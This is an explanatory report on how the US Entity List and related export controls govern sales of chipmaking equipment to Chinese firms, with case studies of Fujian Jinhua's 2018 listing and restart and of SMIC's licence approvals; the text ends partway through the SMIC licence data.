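# The US Entity List and Chinese chipmakers: whether listed firms can still get manufacturing equipment

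## What a listing forbids and what it leaves open

The Entity List is a US trade blacklist of foreign companies, research institutes and individuals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, keeps the list, and anyone who wants to send a listed party an item covered by US export rules must first get a licence from BIS. The list dates from February 1997, according to BIS's *Entity List* page, and at first it named parties that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The US government has since widened the grounds to national security and foreign policy in general, and since 2018 BIS has listed several of China's largest chipmakers.

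Those chipmakers depend on imported machines. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales data from the five companies that dominate the equipment trade. Customers in China spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The total shows that Chinese factories as a group were still buying heavily several years into the listings, but it combines listed and unlisted firms, so it cannot show by itself that listings fail. How these purchases were possible depends on what a chip factory needs and which sales a listing covers.

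### Inside a chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon (wafers), most of them 200 or 300 millimetres across. For each layer, a deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive resist on the film. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist with ultraviolet light. A developing machine washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film below. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Other machines clean and polish the wafer between steps, and inspection tools scan it for defects. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times before being cut into chips, and a fab that lacks one type of tool cannot finish them.

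Five toolmakers sell an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of these machines, according to the Select Committee. ASML, in the Netherlands, has about 83 per cent of the lithography market. Lam Research, in the United States, makes tools for etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, sells the same kinds, plus coating and developing machines. Two other American companies complete the group: Applied Materials, which covers most segments apart from lithography and coating, and KLA, which specialises in inspection and process control. A factory that cannot buy an etching tool from Lam may be able to buy a comparable one from Tokyo Electron. But ASML has only two competitors, Canon and Nikon, and both are strong mainly in older machines. Chinese toolmakers are a growing alternative, though hardly yet in lithography. Their share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to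 over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein in the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

The industry ranks chips by "node", a label in nanometres that roughly tracks how small and densely packed the transistors are. Chips with a smaller node hold more transistors and use less power for the same work. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman, O'Casey and Xing, 2024) sets out the US definition of an advanced chip in force since December 2024. A logic chip, which processes data, counts as advanced if its node is 16/14 nanometres or less or if its transistors are non-planar. NAND memory, which stores data in phones and drives, counts from 128 layers upwards. DRAM, a computer's working memory, counts if each memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres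 or if the chip holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS rewrote the DRAM test because the earlier one, which measured line spacing, let factories raise density through more compact cells or stacking without crossing the threshold.

Many machines can make both mature and advanced chips. Lithography has a clearer division between extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and none has ever gone there. But a factory can use DUV machines to go below 16/14 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes longer and produces fewer working chips per wafer. Many etching tools, implanters and cleaning machines are "node-agnostic", meaning the same model can serve a line for 28-nanometre car chips or one for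 far more advanced processors, so a seller cannot tell from the machine alone how it will be used.

A factory still needs its supplier after a tool is delivered, because parts wear out, software needs updates, and the tool drifts out of adjustment. The Select Committee concluded that without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers, factories cannot keep their existing lines commercially competitive. A listing does not take away machines that are already installed, but it does restrict support for them. A spare part that falls under US rules needs its own licence. So does a software key that renews the right to run a machine, even if the machine arrived before the listing, when no licence was necessary. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* noted in June 2026 that American toolmakers may not service factories in China that make advanced chips, while their Dutch and Japanese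 rivals still may.

### The licence duty

A firm can be put on the list without having broken any law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the test in *License requirements that apply to entities*, section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main body of US export rules. Officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts they can state, that a foreign party has acted contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides which parties to add or remove, and a listed firm may write to it to ask for removal. When BIS listed SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, it cited China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military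 suppliers.

A listing imposes a duty on the seller. Anyone who exports an item subject to the EAR from the United States, ships it from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or transfers it within a country needs a licence if a listed firm is a party to the transaction. Parties include the purchaser, the intermediate and ultimate consignees and the end user, so a sale to a distributor also needs a licence if a listed firm will end up with the machine. The supplier must apply for the licence and wait for an answer, and it faces the penalty for shipping without one. The listed firm files nothing and may keep placing orders. Licence exceptions, which let many exports proceed without an individual licence, are unavailable unless the firm's entry on the list restores them.

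Each entry states a licence requirement, which for Chinese chipmakers usually covers all items subject to the EAR, and a licence review policy, the standard BIS uses to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant has a strong reason, while case-by-case review leaves officials free to approve one. Two listed firms can therefore have very different chances of getting equipment, and one firm's chances can differ from machine to machine. Since December 2024, for example, SMIC's entry has combined a general presumption of denial with case-by-case review for 200-millimetre production, as Friedman and colleagues reported.

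BIS can also require a licence without listing anyone. It does this by sending an individual company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that specified exports to a named customer now need a licence. Section 744.11 allows this where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the customer is a front or agent for a listed firm, or that a shipment would circumvent a listing. Other sections give BIS the same power over military end uses and advanced chip factories. BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. The letter binds only the company that receives it, not its competitors.

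SMIC's case shows how a letter to a supplier differs from a listing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent Applied Materials a letter on 25 September 2020 that required licences for certain items bound for SMIC, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. When BIS listed SMIC on 18 December, the requirement expanded to cover every supplier and every item subject to the EAR.

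### When a machine falls under US rules

Everything so far applies only to items "subject to the EAR", meaning items within US jurisdiction. As the Bureau of Industry and Security warns in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. A seller has to establish whether the machine is within US jurisdiction and, if it is, look for a rule that requires a licence for this buyer, country or use. The Entity List is one such rule, and it does not apply to machines outside US jurisdiction.

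An item can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in three ways. The simplest is by origin or location. The EAR cover anything physically in the United States, including goods in transit between foreign countries, and anything of US origin, wherever it is. An American etching tool that has spent ten years in a factory in Taiwan is still a US-origin item when its owner sells it.

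A foreign-made machine can come in through its American parts. This is the de minimis rule, and for shipments to China the usual threshold is 25 per cent:

US share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished machine × 100

At 25 per cent or below (10 per cent for a few embargoed countries), the machine stays outside the EAR. A component counts as "controlled" only if it would itself need a licence to go to the destination country. BIS instructs companies to ignore part 744 of the regulations, which contains the Entity List, when they work this out.

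Suppose a Japanese company builds a $5 million etching tool with $2 million of American parts, of which only $300,000 worth would need a licence for China as a country. American parts make up 40 per cent of the tool's value, but the share that counts is 6 per cent, even if the customer is a listed firm. An ordinary listing therefore does not widen US jurisdiction over foreign-made machines. The Applied Materials order gives a real example involving ion implanters for SMIC, which could not be operated safely without an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit. Applied Materials arranged for both to be made in Asia and shipped them from Singapore. BIS accepted that they were not subject to the EAR, although the core of the same machine was American and needed a licence.

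The foreign direct product rule is the remaining way US export controls can cover a foreign-made machine, and it depends on the technology behind the machine rather than the parts inside it. In its usual form, the rule covers a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies versions of the rule to particular listed firms by adding a numbered footnote to their entries. Footnote 1 marks Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design company, and its affiliates. BIS has said that this type of rule applies to companies outside the United States.

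Footnote 5 matters most for chipmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in December 2024 after finding that Chinese companies of concern were still buying equipment that foreign plants made with US technology. According to the listing rule, the footnote marks firms that officials judge to be involved in making advanced-node chips, or at risk of it. Its version of the direct product rule is broader than the older ones because it also covers a machine that merely contains a component from a plant with US-derived equipment. Nearly all modern tools therefore fall under the EAR when they are going to a footnote 5 firm, because their control electronics contain chips and nearly all plants that make such chips use some American equipment. BIS advises exporters to treat even a single chip as a warning sign. It also dropped the 25 per cent threshold for most chipmaking tools that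 contain a US-origin chip and are going to these firms.

BIS claimed this jurisdiction but chose not to apply most of it to US allies, so a sale from Japan or the Netherlands to a footnote 5 firm generally needs no US licence. The rule's legal reach is therefore much wider than the set of sales that need permission. Only 16 firms carried the footnote when Friedman and colleagues wrote in December 2024. For listed firms without it, the de minimis calculation determines whether US rules cover a foreign-made tool.

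### Controls that do not depend on the list

A listing applies to a named party. In slides on part 744, the Bureau of Industry and Security classes the Entity List as a "catch-all" control, meaning that it requires licences for items that would not need them based on their type and destination alone. Country-wide controls apply to a type of item and require a licence for every buyer in the country, listed or not.

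The country-wide controls on chipmaking tools date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and certain manufacturing equipment. BIS revised the controls a year later in its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and again in December 2024, when it added a direct product rule for some foreign-made tools going to any buyer in China. ChinaTalk found no substantive update to the equipment controls between December 2024 and June 2026, and the rule BIS issued in November 2026 deals with AI chips and data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes.

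These controls mainly cover machines with features needed for advanced production. Tools that are older or not tied to a particular process node mostly fall under code 3B991 or no specific code, and can be sold to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence. Most of the machines Applied Materials sold SMIC between 2016 and 2020 were of this kind and needed no licence. Once SMIC was listed, every shipment of such tools to it required one.

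Washington is divided over whether controls on named firms work better than country-wide bans. The Select Committee argues that controls on named firms have some effect but that Chinese companies get round them by buying through new entities, and it wants far broader country-wide bans. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would combine the two approaches by stopping sales of DUV immersion lithography machines to all of China and naming five companies in statute as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The argument against a country-wide ban is that it would also harm factories it isn't aimed at. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines, according to the Hindustan Times article. A list spares those factories, provided they are what they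 appear to be. In early December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence act.

Other rules depend on what a factory makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, section 744.23 of the EAR, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the seller knows that it will help make chips at a facility in China that produces advanced-node chips, whoever owns the facility. A seller that does not know whether a Chinese chip factory makes advanced chips still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology on the US control list, including node-agnostic tools. Applications for Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial, while those for factories whose owners have their headquarters in the United States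 or certain allied countries face a presumption of approval. BIS does not apply these factory rules to the footnote 5 firms and relies on the listing instead.

On paper, an unlisted Chinese company that makes 7-nanometre chips cannot freely buy even an ordinary American etching tool. In practice, the control is only as effective as the seller's information about what each factory makes, and a company with several factories may make advanced chips in one and older chips in another.

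Two other American lists often appear in the same reports but have different effects. The Pentagon's 1260H list identifies what the US government considers Chinese military companies, and it mainly affects Pentagon contracts. The Treasury's investment list bars Americans from trading the listed companies' securities. Neither list requires a toolmaker to seek an export licence. The Select Committee's figures count firms on any of the three lists as "restricted", and some of the sales reported under that label went to buyers that were not on the Entity List.

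### One etching tool, four sales

The table shows how the rules in force in early December 2026 apply to four sales of a node-agnostic etching tool classified 3B991. It assumes that the buyer's factory in China makes only older chips and that the seller knows this, so the factory rules do not apply. It also assumes that the listing covers all items subject to the EAR and that the foreign-made tools are below the 25 per cent threshold.

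| Sale | Licence under an ordinary listing? | Licence if the firm has footnote 5? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States to a listed firm | Yes | Yes | The tool is in the United States and so is subject to the EAR. The listing does the rest. |
| From Japan, by a Japanese toolmaker, to a listed firm | No | No | Without the footnote the tool is outside US jurisdiction. With it the tool is inside, but BIS requires no licence for this type of tool from Japan. Japanese export law still applies. |
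| From a US company's plant in Malaysia, which made the tool, to a listed firm | No | Yes | Without the footnote the tool counts as foreign-made and outside US jurisdiction. With it BIS requires a licence, because Malaysia is not among the exempt countries and the seller's parent is American. |
| From the United States to the listed firm's unlisted sister company | No | No | The tool is subject to the EAR, but the buyer is a separate legal person with no entry on the list, and a 3B991 tool needs no licence for China as a country. |

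The result for the US company's foreign plant is the most easily changed of the four, because it depends on where the plant is and whether the plant made the tool. Under section 744.11, the licence requirements for footnote 5 firms vary with the exporting country and the location of the seller's headquarters. BIS treats South Korea more leniently than Malaysia, so the same American company could ship a foreign-made 3B991 tool from South Korea to a footnote 5 firm without a US licence. But if the tool is of US origin and only passes through the plant, the shipment is a reexport of a US item, and the company needs a US licence whichever country it ships from.

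Historically, a parent's listing has not extended to a legally distinct subsidiary, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. In September 2025 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule to extend listings to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, the unlisted sister company can lawfully buy and run the tool. It would need a licence to pass the tool on to the listed firm, because handing over a US-origin machine within China is a transfer under the EAR. The American seller would also have needed a licence for the original sale if it knew, or had reason to know, that the sister company's factory made advanced chips.

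A shipment of equipment to a listed firm or its affiliate breaks US law only if it needed a licence and had none. Sales marked "No" and sales that BIS licensed are legal. The presence of a foreign tool in a listed firm's factory is not enough to establish which of these happened.

### The main listings

- **2018:** Fujian Jinhua, a new DRAM maker.
- **2019:** Huawei, which designs chips and relies on other companies' factories to make them.
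- **2020:** SMIC and several of its subsidiaries, on 18 December.
- **2022:** YMTC, a maker of NAND memory, and PXW, a chipmaker in Shenzhen. The country-wide controls began in October of the same year.
- **2024:** 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, on 2 December. BIS said that they made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or supported China's military-civil fusion policy. It gave footnote 5 to nine of them and to seven firms already on the list.

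## Fujian Jinhua, 2018: a new factory that lost its suppliers

Fujian Jinhua's listing in October 2018 is cited more often than any other Chinese chipmaker's as one that worked. American engineers began leaving the company's factory on the day of the announcement, and three months later the plant was close to running out of materials. But according to press reports, the plant began restarting in late 2022 with help from Huawei, and by 2026 its output was not far below the level Jinhua had planned before the listing.

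### The plant and its technology

Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company is a Chinese state-owned firm, founded in February 2016 solely to make DRAM. At the time, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States controlled about 96 per cent of world output, according to CDRinfo. The Chinese government wanted domestic suppliers, and Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) described Jinhua as one of three intended national champions in memory, alongside YMTC and Hefei Changxin, now called CXMT. Jinhua's factory in Jinjiang, on China's south-eastern coast, cost about $6 billion and was meant to produce 60,000 wafers a month.

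The new company had money but no memory technology. In May 2016 it announced a partnership with United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. UMC would develop a DRAM production process, the steps and machine settings that turn a design into working chips. Jinhua would pay for the work and buy all the equipment, and the two would share the results. UMC also sent engineers to Jinjiang. The Financial Times later reported that there were roughly 300, but a UMC spokesman told Bloomberg that the company had sent only a small number.

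Micron argued that the technology was stolen and sued both companies in the United States in 2017. Federal prosecutors later brought criminal charges. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018), Stephen Chen, the president of a Micron subsidiary in Taiwan, resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC almost immediately. There he arranged the agreement with Jinhua, and he later became Jinhua's president, in charge of the DRAM plant. Prosecutors alleged that two of the Micron employees he recruited brought trade secrets with them, and that one had downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving. UMC (2018) replied that the charges were virtually the same as those in Micron's civil suit and maintained that its memory design differed from Micron's. Jinhua countersued in China, where a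 court banned the sale of some Micron chips.

By October 2018 Jinhua had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, one-twelfth of the target. Full-scale production was due within months. CDRinfo reported that trial production had been scheduled for the end of the year, so the pilot wafers were probably made for development rather than for sale.

### The listing and its stated reasons

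The listing took effect on 30 October 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, set a presumption of denial and allowed no licence exceptions. It exempted only goods already on their way aboard a carrier that day.

The official reasons concerned what the plant might do once it opened. BIS's formal ground was that Jinhua posed a significant risk of becoming involved in activities that could harm US national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave more detail in a press release, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity* (2018). Jinhua was close to completing substantial DRAM capacity, probably with US-origin technology, and the department considered the extra output a threat to the long-term viability of American companies that supplied the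 US military. *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua* (Lawder, 2018) reports that the administration feared cheap Chinese chips could drive those companies out of business. China complained to the World Trade Organization that Washington was protecting American commercial interests.

BIS did not have to prove theft, and its notice does not mention Micron. Prosecutors had filed their indictment on 27 September but kept it sealed until 1 November, two days after the listing took effect.

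### Five months without suppliers

Applied Materials staff left on the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported, and KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers. ASML pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. New equipment stopped arriving. Many Jinhua employees learned that their foreign colleagues were leaving only after they had gone.

Most of this account comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, but part of it is supported by evidence on the record. Applied Materials told investors in November that its sales forecast was weak partly because it had counted on "meaningful" sales to Jinhua. Bloomberg also saw an air waybill for components that Applied had shipped to the plant on 20 September.

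The terms of the listing do not fully explain ASML's departure. The company builds its machines in the Netherlands, so the listing covered them only if they contained more than 25 per cent controlled US content. American-made spare parts would still have needed a licence, which may have been reason enough to leave. ASML declined to comment on individual customers.

UMC also stopped work quickly, announcing on 31 October that it would suspend research and development for Jinhua "until we are cleared to resume by the appropriate authorities", according to Reuters' *Taiwan's UMC halts R&D with Chinese semiconductor firm after U.S. ban* (2018). *UMC posts first loss in decade* (Wang, 2019) reports that by the end of January UMC had idled all the related equipment at its factory in Tainan, Taiwan, and taken a one-off charge of NT$700 million (about $23 million).

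By late January, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua had also returned to Taiwan, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. The newspaper expected production to halt by March because Jinhua was running out of imported materials. Later reports treat the plant as having shut.

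Jinhua had tried to keep going. In November 2018 it was looking for equipment in Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, Bloomberg's sources said, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping to it. Contractors continued to fit out the existing building, though the land set aside for a second factory stood empty. Managers hoped in vain for a political rescue like that of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company whose supplies President Trump had restored earlier that year after a request from President Xi. In January 2019 Jinhua pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges and told the US government it would seek removal from the list.

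### Why the effect was so strong

The listing came when Jinhua was most vulnerable. It had a pilot line with a twelfth of its planned capacity, and it still had to install or tune much of the equipment for the rest. A company with a working production line can keep its installed machines running for a while and earn money from the chips.

Jinhua also depended on other companies' staff for skills it had not yet acquired. Toolmakers' engineers were on the factory floor advising it on how to use their machines, and UMC's engineers were supplying the process those machines would run. A new plant needs both groups at once, because engineers have to adjust each tool to the process and then correct the process based on what the line produces. The two groups left within weeks of each other, leaving Jinhua with the machines already in the building but without most of the people who knew how to turn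 them into a working line.

An established chipmaker is less vulnerable to this kind of withdrawal. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reports that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began pulling staff from YMTC in October 2022, after new US controls on China as a whole. But YMTC was already making memory chips with its own workforce.

Jinhua's imported materials lasted only about five months, if the Financial Times was right about March. Domestic suppliers could not fill the gap, because Chinese toolmakers still had a small share of their home market. A licence was the one lawful way left to get American tools, and the presumption of denial ruled that out.

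Jinhua had other problems besides the lack of equipment, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the listing. UMC was a defendant in the criminal case, which gave it its own reasons to keep its distance from Jinhua. It announced the first suspension a day before prosecutors unsealed the charges, which suggests that the listing prompted that decision. But UMC's engineers mostly went home after the unsealing, when the company faced prosecution as well as an export ban on its partner. The memory market was also weakening, so Jinhua would have had a difficult first year even with its suppliers in place. In *Dark clouds appear in sunny skies*, the industry association SEMI cut its forecast of 2019 equipment spending in China from $17 billion to $12 billion, citing the slowing memory market, trade tensions and project delays among the causes.

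### The criminal case ends in acquittal

UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, and agreed to pay a $60 million fine and help the prosecution. Jinhua went to trial without a jury, and on 27 February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney found it not guilty. She ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges in US criminal trade secrets*. She delivered the verdict orally, according to Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Micron had settled with Jinhua in December 2023, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported.

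The acquittal did not undo the listing, which rested on a judgement about future risk to national security. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a firm by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so a single department can block a removal. Press accounts of Jinhua's status differ. Han wrote in *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* in November 2024 that the company had recently emerged from US sanctions, perhaps referring to the verdict. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI*, from around the start of 2026, still called it blacklisted.

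### A restart with Huawei

By the time of the verdict, the factory was reportedly back in use. *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu) cites a November 2022 Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers and other staff were arriving to help restart production and that the plant was being converted to make logic chips for Huawei. A month later, *Huawei leading China chip dream revival* (Manners, 2022) cited another Nikkei report that construction at the site had resumed. *Huawei Jumps Into Chip Production To Fight US Sanctions* (ChannelNews) reports that Huawei, having lost access to its foreign chip manufacturers, redesigned some of its chips so that older Chinese production lines could make them, starting with chips for telecoms equipment and cars.

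Later reports mostly describe Jinhua as a memory maker again. In April 2024 the technology publication The Information named it as part of a Huawei-led group that aimed to produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips need, by 2026 (summarised in Reuters' *Huawei-led Chinese firms aim to make advanced memory chips by 2026*, 2024). DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported in May 2025 that Jinhua had active production lines. A Financial Times report from the same year, summarised by the market research firm TrendForce, described it as a memory chip supplier in the network of factories around Huawei.

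*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It puts Jinhua's output at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, eight to ten times what the pilot line made in 2018 and at least two-thirds of the original target. About 90 per cent goes to Huawei. Jinhua makes custom DDR4, an older generation of DRAM, on a 25-nanometre process, and there is no sign that it makes high-bandwidth memory.

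These figures are less certain than the events of 2018. Tom's Hardware noted that capacity estimates for Chinese memory factories rest largely on anonymous reporting, and Jinhua did not answer its questions. Earlier in the year, Nikkei Asia had called Jinhua a "former memory chipmaker" whose plant had become a key site for Chinese companies to test new equipment and materials. A factory can make memory and host such tests, but "former" does not fit a company producing 40,000 wafers of DRAM a month. Several outlets describe working production lines, so the restart is reasonably well supported, but the evidence for the reported volume is much weaker.

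The claim that the listing "killed" Jinhua is probably wrong if it means that the company ceased to exist or never made chips in quantity. The listing did help end the partnership with UMC, and the plant then lost about four years. Jinhua also never became the national champion that Beijing had planned. It appears to survive as a captive supplier of an older type of chip, while CXMT, which was not listed, went on to make the newer DDR5. Jinhua was state-owned, and a privately funded start-up might well have gone bankrupt during the closure. The result is mixed when measured against the Commerce Department's own aim. The listing delayed the flood of cheap memory that officials feared, but by late 2024 Han was naming Jinhua among the companies whose DDR4 expansion was disrupting the world market. Most of the plant's output now reportedly goes to Huawei, which is also a listed firm.

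It is unclear how Jinhua equipped a plant of that size. Some of the machines must date from before the listing, when American toolmakers could sell to Jinhua freely. Naura's deliveries and the plant's reported role as a test site suggest Chinese tools make up part of the rest. Jinhua could also have bought Japanese or South Korean machines without a US licence if their controlled American content was low enough, and Bloomberg's sources said it was looking for such machines in 2018. None of the reports on the restart identifies a foreign company that sold Jinhua equipment after the listing, or alleges an illegal sale.

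## SMIC: buying American tools under licence

SMIC's listing was much looser than Fujian Jinhua's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020, and over the next four years it approved more than half of two large toolmakers' applications to supply the company. SMIC, a foundry that makes chips other companies design, was also in a stronger position because it already had several factories in full production, while Jinhua had only a pilot line.

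### The December 2020 entry

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) names SMIC and ten related companies. The licence requirement is the same as Jinhua's, but the presumption of denial is much narrower. BIS applied it only to items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes", meaning 10 nanometres and below, including EUV technology. It would review applications for all other items case by case.

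BIS added 77 parties to the list that day and gave 60 of them a presumption of denial for all items. All eleven SMIC companies got milder terms, even SMIC South, which runs the company's most advanced production line.

SMIC said in a regulatory filing two days later that the listing would not hurt its operations or finances in the short term but would damage its work on more advanced chips, according to Taiwan News. Most of the chips it sold were made with processes larger than 10 nanometres. It had also been stockpiling materials and chemicals, reportedly enough for up to 18 months.

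### Few tools are unique to one node

BIS did not define "uniquely required". *The New "Uniquely Required" Standard of U.S. Export Licensing Policy for SMIC* (2021), by the law firm Orrick, tries to work out its meaning from the regulations' existing definition of "required" technology. That definition covers only the part of a technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a given level of performance. Orrick's example is a car that can reach 300 miles per hour. It needs tyres and fuel to do so, but only the engine is peculiarly responsible for that speed, and the engine still counts if the car can also go slower. Adding "uniquely" narrows the test to an engine that runs at 300 miles per hour and at no other speed.

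On this reading, the presumption of denial covers a machine only if it can make chips at 10 nanometres or below and cannot make larger ones. Hardly any machines fit that description, because so many can make chips at several sizes. In a letter published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul and Rubio Call for Strengthening of Entity List Rules for SMIC* (2020), Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio wrote that nearly 95 per cent of the tools SMIC needed for chips below 10 nanometres could be reused from older generations. They based the figure on public comments by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. The figure is rough and comes from two critics of the listing, but the industry consultant Handel Jones also told the Wall Street Journal that some tools for 14-nanometre chips can make 7-nanometre ones.

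EUV lithography is the clearest example of equipment for the most advanced nodes, and the only technology named in SMIC's Entity List entry. A Dutch ban on EUV sales to China already kept SMIC from buying these machines, so the strictest part of its listing mostly repeated an existing restriction.

BIS added to the confusion by explaining the rule in two conflicting ways. According to Orrick, a senior BIS official told industry representatives that a tool usable both above and below 10 nanometres would get case-by-case review. On another occasion the same official said the presumption of denial covered tools that can reach 10 nanometres and below but also work at larger nodes, which would have included many ordinary machines. Exporters adopted the first reading, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tech Wire Asia (2021). One of the newspaper's sources said the restriction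 "became effectively language that means nothing".

### The fight over two words

McCaul and Rubio wrote their letter three days after the listing. They wanted BIS to replace "uniquely required" with "capable of producing" and to raise the threshold to 16 nanometres, which would have put most of SMIC's tool purchases for its more modern lines under a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department replied that it was prepared to amend the entry if necessary.

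A year later the Defense Department proposed nearly the same change, with a threshold of 14 nanometres. *Shares of China's largest chipmaker sink to lowest close* (Leonard and King, 2021) reported that senior officials from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments were to discuss it at a National Security Council meeting that week. The Defense Department and the council's staff wanted the United States to act alone, but the Commerce Department wanted other toolmaking countries to agree first, because it feared that SMIC would otherwise buy from Tokyo Electron or suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan. In January 2022 Republican senators Hagerty and Cotton (2022) wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, objecting to her department's reported blocking of the new wording. They also asked whether she would support applying the foreign direct product rule to SMIC.

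The committee that runs the Entity List must be unanimous to change an entry or remove a firm, so Commerce alone could have blocked the tougher wording. Most information about the dispute comes from unnamed officials, so the positions of individual departments are less certain than the result. The 2020 policy stayed in SMIC's entry until December 2024.

### How many licences BIS approved

Licence applications are confidential under US law, but the figures for SMIC are public because congressional committees asked for them. The first request went to BIS in November 2020 and covered every listed Chinese company. The first documents arrived in May 2021 and covered only SMIC and Huawei, according to McCaul (2023). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish the totals in October 2021.

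Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* reports that suppliers filed 206 licence applications involving SMIC between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021. BIS approved 188, worth $41.9 billion, returned 17 without a decision and denied one. Of the 169 applications involving Huawei, it approved 113, worth $61.4 billion, returned 48 and denied two. News reports put Huawei's approval rate at 69 per cent, but that figure leaves out six applications whose outcomes the published totals do not give. With those included, the rate is 67 per cent. SMIC was listed more than five weeks into the period, so its figures cover only about four months under the new policy.

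The $41.9 billion cannot be the value of the equipment SMIC received, because it exceeds the $38 billion that all of China spent with the five toolmakers in 2024. The Commerce Department warned at the time that approved applications do not represent shipments and that companies use only about half of all licences, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald. A licence usually lasts four years, and its stated value is the exporter's estimate of what it might sell in that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) adds that a listed firm may be only an intermediary in a transaction and never receive the goods. McCaul nevertheless later described the SMIC figure as $40 billion worth of exports.

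Some of the value may also be counted twice. SMIC's one denied application was worth $57,408,000, and Huawei's two were worth $57,408,002 together, so one application probably involved both companies. If approvals overlapped too, the combined total of almost $103 billion in Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* is too high.

Most of SMIC's licences, 121 of 188, covered goods that needed a licence only because the recipient was listed, not because the technology was sensitive. That category includes simple supplies but also many chipmaking tools that are not specific to any process node.

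The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained figures that are more useful for judging access to equipment, because they come from toolmakers. One company made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. Another made 66 up to September 2024. The table shows these figures alongside the earlier data, with the approval rate calculated in three ways.

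| | All suppliers, Nov 2020 to Apr 2021 | First toolmaker, Jan 2021 to Dec 2024 | Second toolmaker, Jan 2021 to Sept 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 206 | 196 | 66 |
| Approved | 188 | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 1 | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 17 | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | None reported | 32 | 9 |
| Approved, as share of all applications | 91% | 56% | 59% |
| Approved, leaving out pending cases | 91% | 67% | 68% |
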